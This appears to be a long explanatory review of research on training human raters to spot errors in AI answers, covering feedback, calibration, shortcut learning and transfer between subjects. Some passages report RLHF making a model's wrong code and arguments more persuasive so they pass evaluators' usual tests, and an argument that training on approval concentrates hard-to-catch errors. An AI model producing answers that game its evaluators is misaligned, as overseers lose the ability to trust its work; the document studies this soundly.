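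Lie-detection training can also make people more accurate. Researchers who pooled 30 controlled studies found an overall improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. In the eleven studies that reported lies and truths separately, trainees got better at recognising lies (0.42 standard deviations) and hardly changed at recognising truths (0.06). If training had only made them more suspicious, they would have got worse at recognising truths. When a course taught the signs of honesty instead, only the recognition of truths improved, so people seem to get better at recognising whatever they are taught to look for. Courses on the content of what people said worked best, while feedback had only a small effect. This is mildly encouraging for raters, who have only content to judge, provided their course teaches them what to look for.

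### The mix of answers in the practice set

Trainees can learn to be suspicious from the answer key, without anyone telling them to be. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) showed this with online workers who sorted product search results. For example, an iPhone case returned in a search for an iPhone belonged under "Not Matching". Workers first had to complete 20 practice items, with explanations of their mistakes. They then got five more items with known answers for every 20 results they judged.

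The researchers split the workers into five groups and gave each a different mix of gold items. The share of gold items whose correct label was "Not Matching" ranged from 8% to 84%. All the groups then judged the same test set, in which "Not Matching" was correct for 83% of results. The average worker's accuracy rose steadily with the share of "Not Matching" items in training, from 69.0% to 79.0%. A worker who chose "Not Matching" every time would have scored 83%, higher than any group's average.

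By a rough calculation from the published averages, workers whose gold items were 47% "Not Matching" gave that label to 77% of the results that deserved it and to about 28% of those that did not. For workers whose gold items were 84% "Not Matching", the figures were 83% and about 37%. Their ability to tell the two kinds of result apart (d′) was about 1.3 in both groups, so the second group was four points more accurate because it chose the more common answer more often. If only 10% of the results had deserved the label, the same habit would have lowered accuracy from about 73% to 65%. Only 25 workers in the first group and 17 in the second passed the training, so the exact figures are uncertain.

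Majority votes among several workers were also most accurate in the group with the balanced mix (47%), at 87.7%, compared with 85% in the 84% group. Voting can cancel mistakes that workers make independently, but not a bias they all share.

Managers who build a course on AI answers have good reason to include many wrong ones, since trainees learn little about errors from a set that has hardly any. But trainees may also come to expect errors to be common. Managers can easily detect this by reporting separately how often trainees flag right answers and wrong answers.

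### Different feedback for different skills

Raters who hear only "correct" or "wrong" learn how they are doing but not what they missed. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested this kind of feedback on a simple task. Participants saw a grid of letters for half a second and judged whether it held more Xs or more Os. About half learned after each attempt whether they had been right.

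Among 443 people trained for a single day, feedback made no difference to sensitivity. The researchers then trained a further 75 people for seven days, with 500 attempts a day, and again found no difference. Feedback did change people's strategy, making them less inclined to favour one letter, and their confidence matched their ability better. Sensitivity may have had little room to improve, because it depended on what people could see in half a second. A rater with ten minutes and a search engine can do more with feedback. Even so, the experiment shows that feedback on thousands of attempts can reduce a person's bias without improving their sensitivity.

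Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two richer kinds of feedback. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students with no background in art history, who gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received "performance feedback", which consisted of a graph comparing each student's confidence with their accuracy and a few minutes of advice. A second received "environmental feedback", which consisted of a 30-minute lesson on the features of each period and practice on 20 slides. A third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides, half hard and half easy. Overconfidence in the table is average confidence minus the percentage correct.

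| Training | Hard slides, % correct | Hard slides, overconfidence | Easy slides, % correct | Easy slides, overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 56.2 to 58.3 | 18.8 to 10.6 | 72.6 to 74.6 | 4.2 to −2.2 |
| Art history lesson | 57.0 to 71.4 | 17.6 to 18.4 | 73.9 to 81.1 | 4.1 to 11.2 |
| None | 58.2 to 60.4 | 18.8 to 16.8 | 74.8 to 79.4 | 4.9 to 2.3 |

Performance feedback cut students' overconfidence on the hard slides by eight points but did not help them tell the periods apart. On the easy slides, where they had been only slightly overconfident, it made them mildly underconfident. Kelly and Mandel's analysts also shifted toward underconfidence.

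The lesson instead raised accuracy on the hard slides by 14 points, and the students' probabilities separated the two periods much better. But the students remained as overconfident as before on the hard slides and became more overconfident on the easy ones. Their gain on the easy slides was not reliably larger than untrained students' gain, which shows why the comparison group was needed.

Both kinds of feedback are therefore useful in a rater course. A score report showing how often a trainee's 90% judgments were right helps the trainee adjust their confidence. To improve discernment, the trainee has to learn what was wrong with the answer and how a reader could have noticed. In the disease-test example, the trainee would learn that among people who test positive, the healthy far outnumber the sick.

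### When extra suspicion is worth having

Suspicion without discernment can still be useful. Flagging more answers pays off when

w × (rise in H) × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − w) × (rise in F) × (cost of a false alarm).

In the opening example, H and F both rise by 20 points, so whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends only on the share of answers that are wrong and on how much harm a missed error and a false alarm each do. If 80% of answers are wrong, it is worthwhile even when a false alarm does almost four times as much harm as a missed error. If 10% are wrong, a missed error has to do more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and if 5% are wrong, more than 19 times. A level of suspicion that suited an error-prone model can therefore do more harm than good when raters judge its more accurate successor.

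Suppose a project checks 1,000 medical answers, 100 of which are wrong, and a pharmacist spends five minutes reviewing each flagged answer. The more suspicious rater catches 20 more errors and raises 180 more false alarms. Those false alarms take 15 hours of the pharmacist's time, or 45 minutes for each additional error caught. That is worth the time for dosage errors that could kill someone, but not for misspelled drug names.

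Each further gain in detection adds more false alarms than the last. With the same sensitivity, a rater who flagged 90% of wrong answers would also flag about 57% of right ones. The last ten points of detection would add 17 points of false alarms. If 10% of answers are wrong, that increase would be worthwhile only if a missed error were nearly 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

These calculations apply when someone reviews the flagged answers. If a rater's verdicts go straight into training as labels, nobody corrects the false alarms, and each one penalises the model for a correct answer.

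## Do raters learn the surface signs of the errors they were shown?

A manager can detect growing suspicion by scoring right and wrong answers separately, but trainees can still pass this check by learning to flag a feature that the wrong answers in the practice set happen to share. They will then flag more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, which looks like better sensitivity, but the gain disappears when the feature no longer coincides with the errors.

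### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a practice set contains 50 right and 50 wrong medical answers, all from one model. The statistics this model invents tend to be precise, so 40 of the wrong answers contain a figure like "37.4% of patients", as do 10 of the right ones. A trainee accepts one of the wrong answers, learns of the mistake, and looks for the sign they missed. The real error may be a confusion between two drugs, which is harder to notice than a decimal point because it takes some knowledge of pharmacology. The trainee flags the next answer with a decimal point as wrong, and the system marks the verdict correct. After a few more successes, the guess has become a rule, though perhaps not one the trainee could put into words.

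A trainee who flags every precise figure scores 80% on this set, with a d′ of 1.68. Suppose a second trainee has learned to doubt any confident claim until they have checked it, and that checking exposes 70% of wrong answers and leads the trainee to reject 10% of right ones. That trainee also scores 80%. The two come apart only on other answers:

| Balanced set of answers | Wrong answers with a precise figure | Right answers with a precise figure | Score of the trainee who flags figures | Score of the trainee who checks |
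|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Figures unrelated to errors | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Figures more common in right answers | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The second trainee's rule depends on what the rater has checked rather than how the answer looks, so it still works when the model's style changes. It takes longer to apply, and it can't by itself show whether an answer is right, because an unchecked right answer deserves as much doubt as an unchecked wrong one. A rater who flags everything they couldn't check has become more suspicious but not more accurate. When a question has no answer key, the rater can often still check parts of the answer, such as the arithmetic or a quoted source, and the habit helps about as much as those checks do.

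### Learning to recognise AI text

Research on AI-written text shows that feedback can quickly teach people surface signs. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested 254 native Czech speakers with an average age of 24. They took passages from a corpus that ranges from blogs and fiction to transcribed speech, and had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. Participants saw 17 pairs of continuations, one by GPT-4o and one by the human author, each about 100 words long, and tried to pick the human one. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the other group saw only their overall results at the end.

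People with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without it. Everyone chose between two texts, so becoming more suspicious of both could not have produced the gain. Under the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without it. The odds of a correct choice rose by about 5% from each pair to the next for people with feedback, but did not change reliably for the others. The researchers never told participants what to look for.

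Feedback reduced but did not eliminate participants' tendency to assume that the easier text to read was the human one. This assumption was usually wrong, because they found the AI text easier in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a correct choice were almost eight times as high when the human text seemed easier than when it did not. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high.

Participants without feedback also seemed to expect AI text to be static (heavy on nouns and light on verbs), formal, tightly connected and spread over several topics. They were more accurate when GPT-4o's text had these traits. Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback corrected these assumptions, because none of the four traits had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the feedback group. The estimates support this for static style, whose effect was almost three quarters smaller with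 feedback. The effect of formality was nearly the same in both groups (0.33 without feedback and 0.28 with it, in log-odds), so feedback may not have corrected that assumption.

Confidence improved more usefully than it did for the intelligence analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study. Average confidence was about the same with and without feedback. But people without feedback did worst when they were most certain, scoring below 50%, while people with feedback were right much more often when they felt sure.

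The texts covered many genres, so participants had not just learned the signs of one type of writing. However, every AI text came from one version of GPT-4o, following one instruction, with the model set to choose its most likely next word. The researchers did not test a second model, a second language or the same people later. Participants may therefore have learned only how GPT-4o writes in Czech, rather than how AI writes in general.

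Style is also legitimate evidence of who wrote a text, which is what this task tests, but not of whether the text is true. A rater who learns how one model sounds when it is wrong has therefore learned a shortcut. This is a concern for rater training because people learned GPT-4o's style from just 17 pairs, with no feedback beyond "correct" or "wrong".

Other attempts have had smaller effects. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% after brief exposure and self-training. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports a result of only about 55% for an earlier set of training methods, and Milička and colleagues cite an experiment in which immediate feedback produced no gain.

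Evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI helps people recognise its writing. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, annotators who write with language models every day recognise AI non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to specific cues. In the Czech study, frequent users of AI did no better than others. The signs experts use may also not last. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that automated detectors performed substantially worse after researchers rewrote machine text in a more human style.

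### Teaching people where a model fails

A trainer can tell people which kinds of task a model gets wrong instead of leaving them to find the signs themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm looked for groups of similar tasks on which people had relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. Participants then took one lesson per group. They attempted an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read a description of the group with advice to use or ignore the AI on such tasks. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

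In one study, people used an AI to help them look for traffic lights in blurred road images. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had not. In the other study, people answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. The lessons made no difference to their accuracy, which was 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without.

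Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people scored 52.8% on these questions without the AI, while GPT-3.5 scored 72.9%, so a person who distrusted the AI often had no better answer. The second is that GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which warned people whether or not they had taken the lessons.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) re-examined this null result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They asked whether the model had any failure patterns worth teaching, whether the algorithm had found them, and whether accuracy on the questions was the right measure.

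To decide if a pattern is worth teaching, they defined two quantities. Let W be the set of all the model's wrong answers, C the set of all its correct ones, and G the group of answers that fit the pattern. Then

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group for each correct one. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 maths problems wrong. Of the 1,000 problems, 90 involve fractions, and the model gets 30 of those wrong and 60 right. "Problems with fractions" then has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.5, the lowest ratio the researchers considered worth teaching. But a rater who flagged every answer about fractions as wrong would reject two right answers for each wrong one. A rater can use a pattern like this to decide which answers to check, but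 still has to check them.

Some error patterns were worth teaching, but they differed greatly between models. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five skills at or above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. So at least four of the five skills worth warning people about with GPT-3.5 fell below the threshold for GPT-4o.

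The algorithm was part of the problem. The researchers scored its descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known patterns, and they averaged 3.25 at best. A simpler method, showing a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored as high as 4.5. Participants in the original study may therefore have learned descriptions that were too vague or slightly wrong.

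Accuracy on the questions also depends on both how well people judge the AI and how well they answer unaided, since a person can rightly distrust the AI and then choose a wrong answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions. Participants then studied the original descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same 20 questions. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

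This result is encouraging but weak. There was no untaught group, so participants may have improved simply by thinking about the same questions twice. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that fitted none of the descriptions. The descriptions can hardly explain that rise, and participants may instead have changed how readily they relied on the AI in general.

The results by subject also show how a taught sign can mislead people. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them. Each subject had very few questions, so the individual figures are unreliable, but people evidently need practice deciding when a pattern applies as well as knowledge of the pattern.

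### Planted errors and natural ones

A training course needs many answers with known errors, and the easiest way to get them is to insert the errors deliberately. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this at OpenAI to train language models that review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. For comparison, the researchers collected bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a rater had already noticed.

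The planted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones and more severe on average. But the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught, so natural errors may be harder to find than this comparison suggests. The set left out the mistakes everyone had missed, which are the ones a rater course most needs to address.

The team found evidence that such mistakes existed. They ran a critic on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, mostly on subjects other than code, and asked people to review the answers it criticised. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters re-examined "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave ratings that low only 6% of the time.

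The critic learned mostly from planted bugs and came to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them. Even so, it reviewed natural bugs better than a comparable model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, perhaps because raters agreed less about critiques when nobody had told them where the bug was. People may learn differently from language models, but a trainee scored on planted errors has the same incentive to ignore rare types, because missing them barely lowers the score.

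The team also checked whether the inserted bugs had an obvious giveaway, by training classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers did poorly, so there was probably no simple sign for people to learn. A course designer could run the same check before using a practice set. If a simple program can pick out the wrong answers using only length, punctuation and the number of figures, trainees can learn to do the same.

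Automated detectors that recognise planted errors can work much less well on natural ones. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write intentionally flawed code, and a detector based on the model's internal activity recognised its incorrect programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993). Wen and colleagues later improved the method, but it did little better than guessing on incorrect programs from their own model, which had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

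### Why learned signs stop working

Surface signs become outdated whenever developers release a model that makes different mistakes, as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o shows. This can happen faster if the developers train the model on the raters' verdicts.

Suppose half of a model's wrong answers have a surface sign that trained raters recognize. The raters catch 90% of those and 30% of the others, or 60% overall. Of 100 wrong answers, they accept 5 with the sign and 35 without it. If the next model learns from the accepted answers, and its errors have the same mix as the accepted errors, only one in eight will have the sign. The same raters will then catch 37.5% of wrong answers. After a second round they will catch about 31%, although their skill has not changed.

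This can still be a good outcome if the new model gives right answers where the old one gave obviously wrong ones, since it then makes fewer errors in total. The danger is that it replaces obvious errors with ones that are harder to spot. The experiments by Wen and colleagues were closer to this second case, as RLHF made outputs more persuasive but hardly more correct.

In their programming study, this happened to particular signs. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, such as by reading past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model made fewer of these mistakes. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Before RLHF, an incorrect program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests.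 One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program from before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easy to find.

In this study, the reward imitated how evaluators tested programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of rewarding a model for passing the checks that evaluators are known to use. The change was similar in the reading study, where the reward models were trained on human judgments. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. A rater who had learned to look for such contradictions would have found fewer of them after RLHF.

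In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that if developers train such systems on human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would. An AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewers who had practised only on human errors would have no reason to check the file name. This is a reason to practise on real AI errors, although that doesn't help with errors nobody has caught.

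Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges is unlikely to be enough, because human judgment has basic limits. They put more hope in methods that divide a hard question into easier ones, but acknowledge that some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgments, so better judges would help there too. They argue for this view without testing it in an experiment, and they accept that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch.

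The argument is strongest when raters' verdicts become training data. If a separate group of raters only evaluates finished models, developers select much less strongly for errors that group misses. They still do so to some extent when they keep whichever version scores best.

### Telling a shortcut from a skill

A trainer who suspects that raters treat a surface sign, such as a precise figure, as evidence of an error can test them on right answers that contain the sign and wrong answers that lack it, alongside the usual combinations. If raters flag 45% of the right answers that contain a precise figure and 15% of those that don't, the 30-point gap measures how much the figures sway them. Giving untrained raters the same test would help show whether people already had the habit before training.

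This only works for signs that the trainer has thought of. Trainees can help by writing down what they look for, and a simple classifier may find signs that nobody has noticed. The Czech researchers used a version of this test. They asked which text in each pair was easier to read, so they could see how much accuracy fell when the easier text was the wrong choice.

To test whether raters rely on surface signs, including unknown ones, the trainer can leave one model's answers out of the course and use them only in a test at the end. A lower score on those answers doesn't prove that trainees learned a shortcut, because the new model's errors may be harder to spot. The trainer can account for this by comparing trained and untrained raters on the same answers. If trained raters score ten points higher than untrained raters on the practice model's answers but no higher on the new model's, their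 advantage was specific to the practice model. The practice model's successor is a good choice for this test because raters are likely to evaluate its answers next.

Raters can also show the reason for a verdict by marking the faulty passage and explaining what is wrong with it. A rater who flagged an answer because of its decimal point will not be able to point to the drugs that the answer confused. McAleese and colleagues scored critiques of code similarly, by asking contractors whether each critique had identified a particular bug chosen in advance. The contractors agreed with one another more on this than on questions such as whether a critique was thorough.

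Some errors are hard to locate, because an answer may be wrong through something it leaves out, or a bug may be spread over many lines. Raters may also find a real error that the answer key missed, so someone has to review the explanations that don't match the key. And people who know they must explain an error will probably read more carefully than they do in normal work. A trainer can reduce this effect by collecting ordinary verdicts first and then asking raters to explain a random sample of them.

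## Does the skill carry over to a different subject?

A rater trained on medical answers may later judge contracts or tax returns, where the facts, vocabulary and typical mistakes are different. Psychologists have studied such shifts mostly through calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. In almost all of these experiments, people judged their own answers rather than an AI's, so the results apply to raters only by analogy.

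### Judging your own answer and judging an AI's

*The Psychology of Confidence*, a Perceptronics report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes how people judge their own answers to factual questions. They read the question, consider its context, search their memory, consult any other sources and settle on a best guess. They then weigh the evidence for and against the guess and turn the resulting feeling into a number or a phrase.

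A rater judging an AI's answer takes most of the same steps, except that the AI has already supplied the guess. The rater still has to weigh the evidence on both sides and choose a rating, so lessons about those steps could help with both tasks. Someone who has learned to look for reasons their own answer might be wrong can do the same with an AI's answer.

Judging an AI's answer draws on different evidence from judging your own, though. When people answer a question themselves, they may notice that they hesitated or nearly chose something else. An AI's answer reaches the rater as finished prose, which may show no sign of doubt. People who know little about a subject also tend to have little to say about it, which can warn them that they are guessing. An AI can give them three fluent paragraphs on the same subject, and calibration training on their own answers gives them no practice at not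 being swayed by that fluency.

Calibration can improve because a trainee shifts all their confidence ratings up or down, or because their confidence gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only the second, a gain in what psychologists call resolution, resembles a rater's sensitivity. Suppose a trainee answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and is 90% confident in every answer. If the trainee lowers every rating to 70%, calibration becomes perfect, but the trainee still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. A second trainee also gets 70 right, but is 95% confident in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and about 33% confident in the other 40, of which 13 are right. Both trainees are now well calibrated, but only the second could pick out the answers worth sending to a specialist.

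People can lower their confidence in any subject without knowing anything about it, so better resolution in a new subject would be much stronger evidence than lower confidence that raters can learn to spot errors there.

### Early experiments

The psychologists Adams and Adams described an early test of transfer in 1961. Over four days, eight volunteers estimated the share of blue dots in an array, judged whether general statements were true, and lifted weights blindfolded. They received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On the fifth day, they judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did for eight people who had received no feedback. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) note in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* that the improvement was smaller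 on the new task than on the trained ones.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, trained people far more intensively, with 11 sessions of 200 judgments and detailed feedback after each. Calibration improved considerably, and the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, produced the same pattern.

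Almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. If people had been gradually learning to sense which of their answers were wrong, the later sessions should have helped more. It looks more like they corrected how they used the confidence numbers, which a person can do as soon as they learn that the answers they were 90% sure of are right only 75% of the time.

People who know about overconfidence can make this kind of correction without improving their resolution. Perceptronics describes a test in which three groups answered 500 general-knowledge questions. Eight academics who studied confidence were slightly underconfident on average, while twelve untrained people were overconfident on all but the easiest questions. But the academics' confidence tracked differences in their own knowledge no better than the untrained people's did. The researchers concluded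 that the academics had made a technical correction, and that greater sensitivity would require a change in how people think.

The third group was 15 people who had received extensive training a year earlier. They did somewhat better than the untrained group, so some of the benefit had lasted. This does not show that people can use the training in a different subject.

Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested whether feedback on general-knowledge questions would improve people's confidence judgments about eyewitness memories. Some of the 96 participants learned how overconfident they had been on the general-knowledge questions before they answered questions about a film clip. The feedback lowered their confidence in what they had seen but did not improve their calibration or resolution.

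Lower confidence doesn't always improve calibration, because the calibration score compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. A general drop in confidence improves the score where people were overconfident and worsens it where they were about right or underconfident. Bornstein and Zickafoose had hoped such feedback might make witnesses more useful to a jury, but a witness who is less sure of everything doesn't help the jury decide which details to believe.

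### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

Babadimas and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether the skill transfers from general knowledge to a professional subject. They recruited 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum engineering school in Australia. For each question, participants gave a low and a high number, aiming to be 80% confident that the answer lay between them. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the answer 80% of the time.

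Everyone first answered 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then divided participants into two groups with similar scores. One group received a document that explained overconfidence, showed how often their own ranges had missed, and advised them to recognise their overconfidence and give wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 new general-knowledge questions and 20 questions on petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a certain kind of sandstone is than coal.

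| Share of ranges containing the true value | Trained group (25 people) | Control group (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, before training | 42% | about half |
| General knowledge, after training | 59% | about half |
| Petroleum engineering, after training | 50% | about half |

The trained group gained 17 points on general knowledge, and its score on petroleum questions was eight points above its starting score. The transfer ratio is therefore

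(50 − 42) / (59 − 42) = 8/17 ≈ 0.47.

The trained group did no better than the control group on the petroleum questions, although about half of the improvement seems to have carried over. If both groups would have scored about 50% without training, training produced no gain on the petroleum questions and the transfer ratio was zero.

The two comparisons disagree because the trained group started lower than the control group. It rose from 42% to about the control group's level on petroleum questions. The training may have helped people who really were more overconfident than the controls at the start. Or the trained group may have been unlucky on the first test and would probably have scored higher on the next one without any training. In that case, the gain on general knowledge was about nine points rather than 17, and none of it carried over.

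The experiment is too small to decide between these explanations. The test statistics imply a margin of error of about seven points on the eight-point gain, and the initial difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. After dividing the participants, the researchers also moved two people from the trained group to the control group because they had failed a quiz on the training document, which could have made the groups less comparable. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was far from complete.

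Even complete transfer would have been limited evidence of skill, because participants could widen their ranges, as the document advised, without noticing which of their estimates were unreliable.

The participants' backgrounds are another reason for caution. Thirty-one of the 54 had already taken a course that taught calibration, yet before the experiment's training they were no better calibrated than the others. The researchers suspect the earlier lessons had faded without regular practice. The people trained a year before the Perceptronics test had kept some of their ability, but their training had been much more extensive.

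### Failing to recognise a familiar problem

Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the training did not carry over fully because of recognition failure, which is when people know a method that would work on a new problem but do not notice that it applies. The idea comes from research on analogies. People can solve an unfamiliar problem by using the solution to an earlier one with the same structure, but they often miss the resemblance when the subject and wording differ.

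The earlier disease-test example shows how this could happen. The trainee has learned that when a disease is rare, most people who test positive may be healthy. A month later, the trainee grades an AI's answer about credit-card fraud. One transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an alarm classifies both fraudulent and honest transactions correctly 99% of the time. The AI answers that a flagged transaction is 99% likely to be fraudulent. The correct figure is again about 9%, and the trainee knows the arithmetic needed to find it. But a trainee who remembers the lesson as a fact about medical tests may not think of it when the question is about banking.

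A researcher can test for recognition failure by giving some people a hint. In the petroleum experiment, the hint could have been a reminder to use the training on the engineering questions too. If people with the reminder had done better than those without it, the people without it must have known the method but failed to apply it. In a test of raters, the reminder would have to be about the method, such as checking how common fraud is. A reminder that the answer might be wrong would make raters more suspicious whether or not they had learned the method.

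A hint would not help a rater who lacks knowledge the question requires, such as which statute applies to a legal question. A method can also be wrong for the new subject, as when a rater trained in medicine to check whether a study had a control group moves to contract law. Trainers who see poor transfer therefore need to know the reason before they change the course.

Babadimas and colleagues did not test whether a hint would help, so recognition failure is only a possible explanation of their result. It would be slightly surprising, because the general and engineering questions had the same format, with 80% ranges for both, and participants received the links to both tests together. The researchers suggest that people may think differently about a subject they have studied than about general knowledge, and keep the two kinds of knowledge separate. The students may also have been reluctant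 to give wide ranges because they felt that engineers ought to know the answers. The experiment was small, so the result may also be due to chance.

### From an app to football forecasts

A larger study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found more encouraging results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Students who used a more challenging version of the app's general training, which took less than 30 minutes, became modestly less overconfident and better calibrated in their football forecasts. Their forecasts were also slightly more accurate by Brier score.

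The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a student picks the winner in 70% of games and is 90% confident each time. The average score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25.

If the same student makes the same picks with 70% confidence, the average score falls to 0.21. So the score can improve even if the student is no better at picking winners or at telling safe picks from risky ones. The students' better scores could therefore reflect a general drop in overconfidence.

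Football is a different subject from the generic training, and nobody had an answer key when the students made their forecasts. In that respect, the study is closer to the problem of unverifiable questions than the petroleum experiment is. But moving from facts to forecasts may be easier than it seems. In three experiments, Perceptronics researchers found almost no difference between people's confidence in predictions about the coming month and other people's confidence in factual answers of similar difficulty.

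Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept because the effect was modest. They also relied on matching, which compares people who fall into the same broad categories on chosen characteristics. Matching can't rule out differences the researchers didn't measure, such as how seriously students took the exercise.

### From brightness to memory

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) makes the most ambitious claim of transfer. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, including knowing when one is probably wrong. The researchers trained people to judge their confidence in a visual task, then tested whether their confidence judgments also improved in a memory task.

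In the visual task, participants saw two images, chose the one with brighter lines, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time. Participants made 2,160 of these decisions over eight training sessions. After every 27 decisions, 29 participants earned points according to how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Another 32 earned points for the difficulty level they had reached. Before and after training, all participants also did the memory task, choosing which of two words or shapes they had seen earlier.

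To calculate the points for confidence, the researchers turned each rating into a probability p of being right, so that ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 became 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The calibration score for each decision was

1 − (a − p)²,

where a is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The scores of people who received feedback on their confidence rose, while the other group's scores fell. The improvement was about as large in the memory task as in the visual task, although nobody had received feedback on memory.

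A person can raise their calibration score without getting better at sensing when they are wrong. Someone who is right 75% of the time will average 0.64 if they always give a rating of 2, and 0.81 if they always give a 3. Average confidence rose sharply in the group that received feedback on it, so the calibration score alone does not show that resolution carried over.

To separate the two effects, Carpenter and colleagues also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a person's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, relative to what their task performance would predict. Efficiency improved after training, and simulations showed that higher confidence alone would have reduced it. But the researchers could not tell from the data whether the gain extended to the memory task. Participants' efficiency on that task was already high before training, which may have left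 little room for improvement.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that there had been any real improvement that could transfer. They reanalysed the original data and found that efficiency rose between the pre-training test and the first training session, then stayed about the same. Average confidence rose just as abruptly. Real learning over 2,160 decisions should have been more gradual.

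They identified two other possible causes. Participants could earn rewards for good confidence ratings during training but not in the test before it. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. Before training, participants would naturally have used a rating of 1, "very low confidence", for a guess, which is right half the time, but the points system treated a 1 as certainty of being wrong. Since people are rarely certain that they have just chosen wrongly, they could earn more by using mainly 3s and 4s.

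Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale that ran consistently from 50% to 100%. Efficiency did not improve. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one, which met the researchers' preset stopping rule. If the training did not improve efficiency on the trained task, there was no gain to carry over to a different task.

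The replication also has weaknesses. Only 18 people remained in the final analysis, and the researchers compared them with the original control group instead of recruiting a new one. The new participants also began with somewhat higher efficiency, perhaps because they were earning rewards from the start, so they may have had less room to improve. The original claim is now in serious doubt, but a sample this small can't establish that such training never works.

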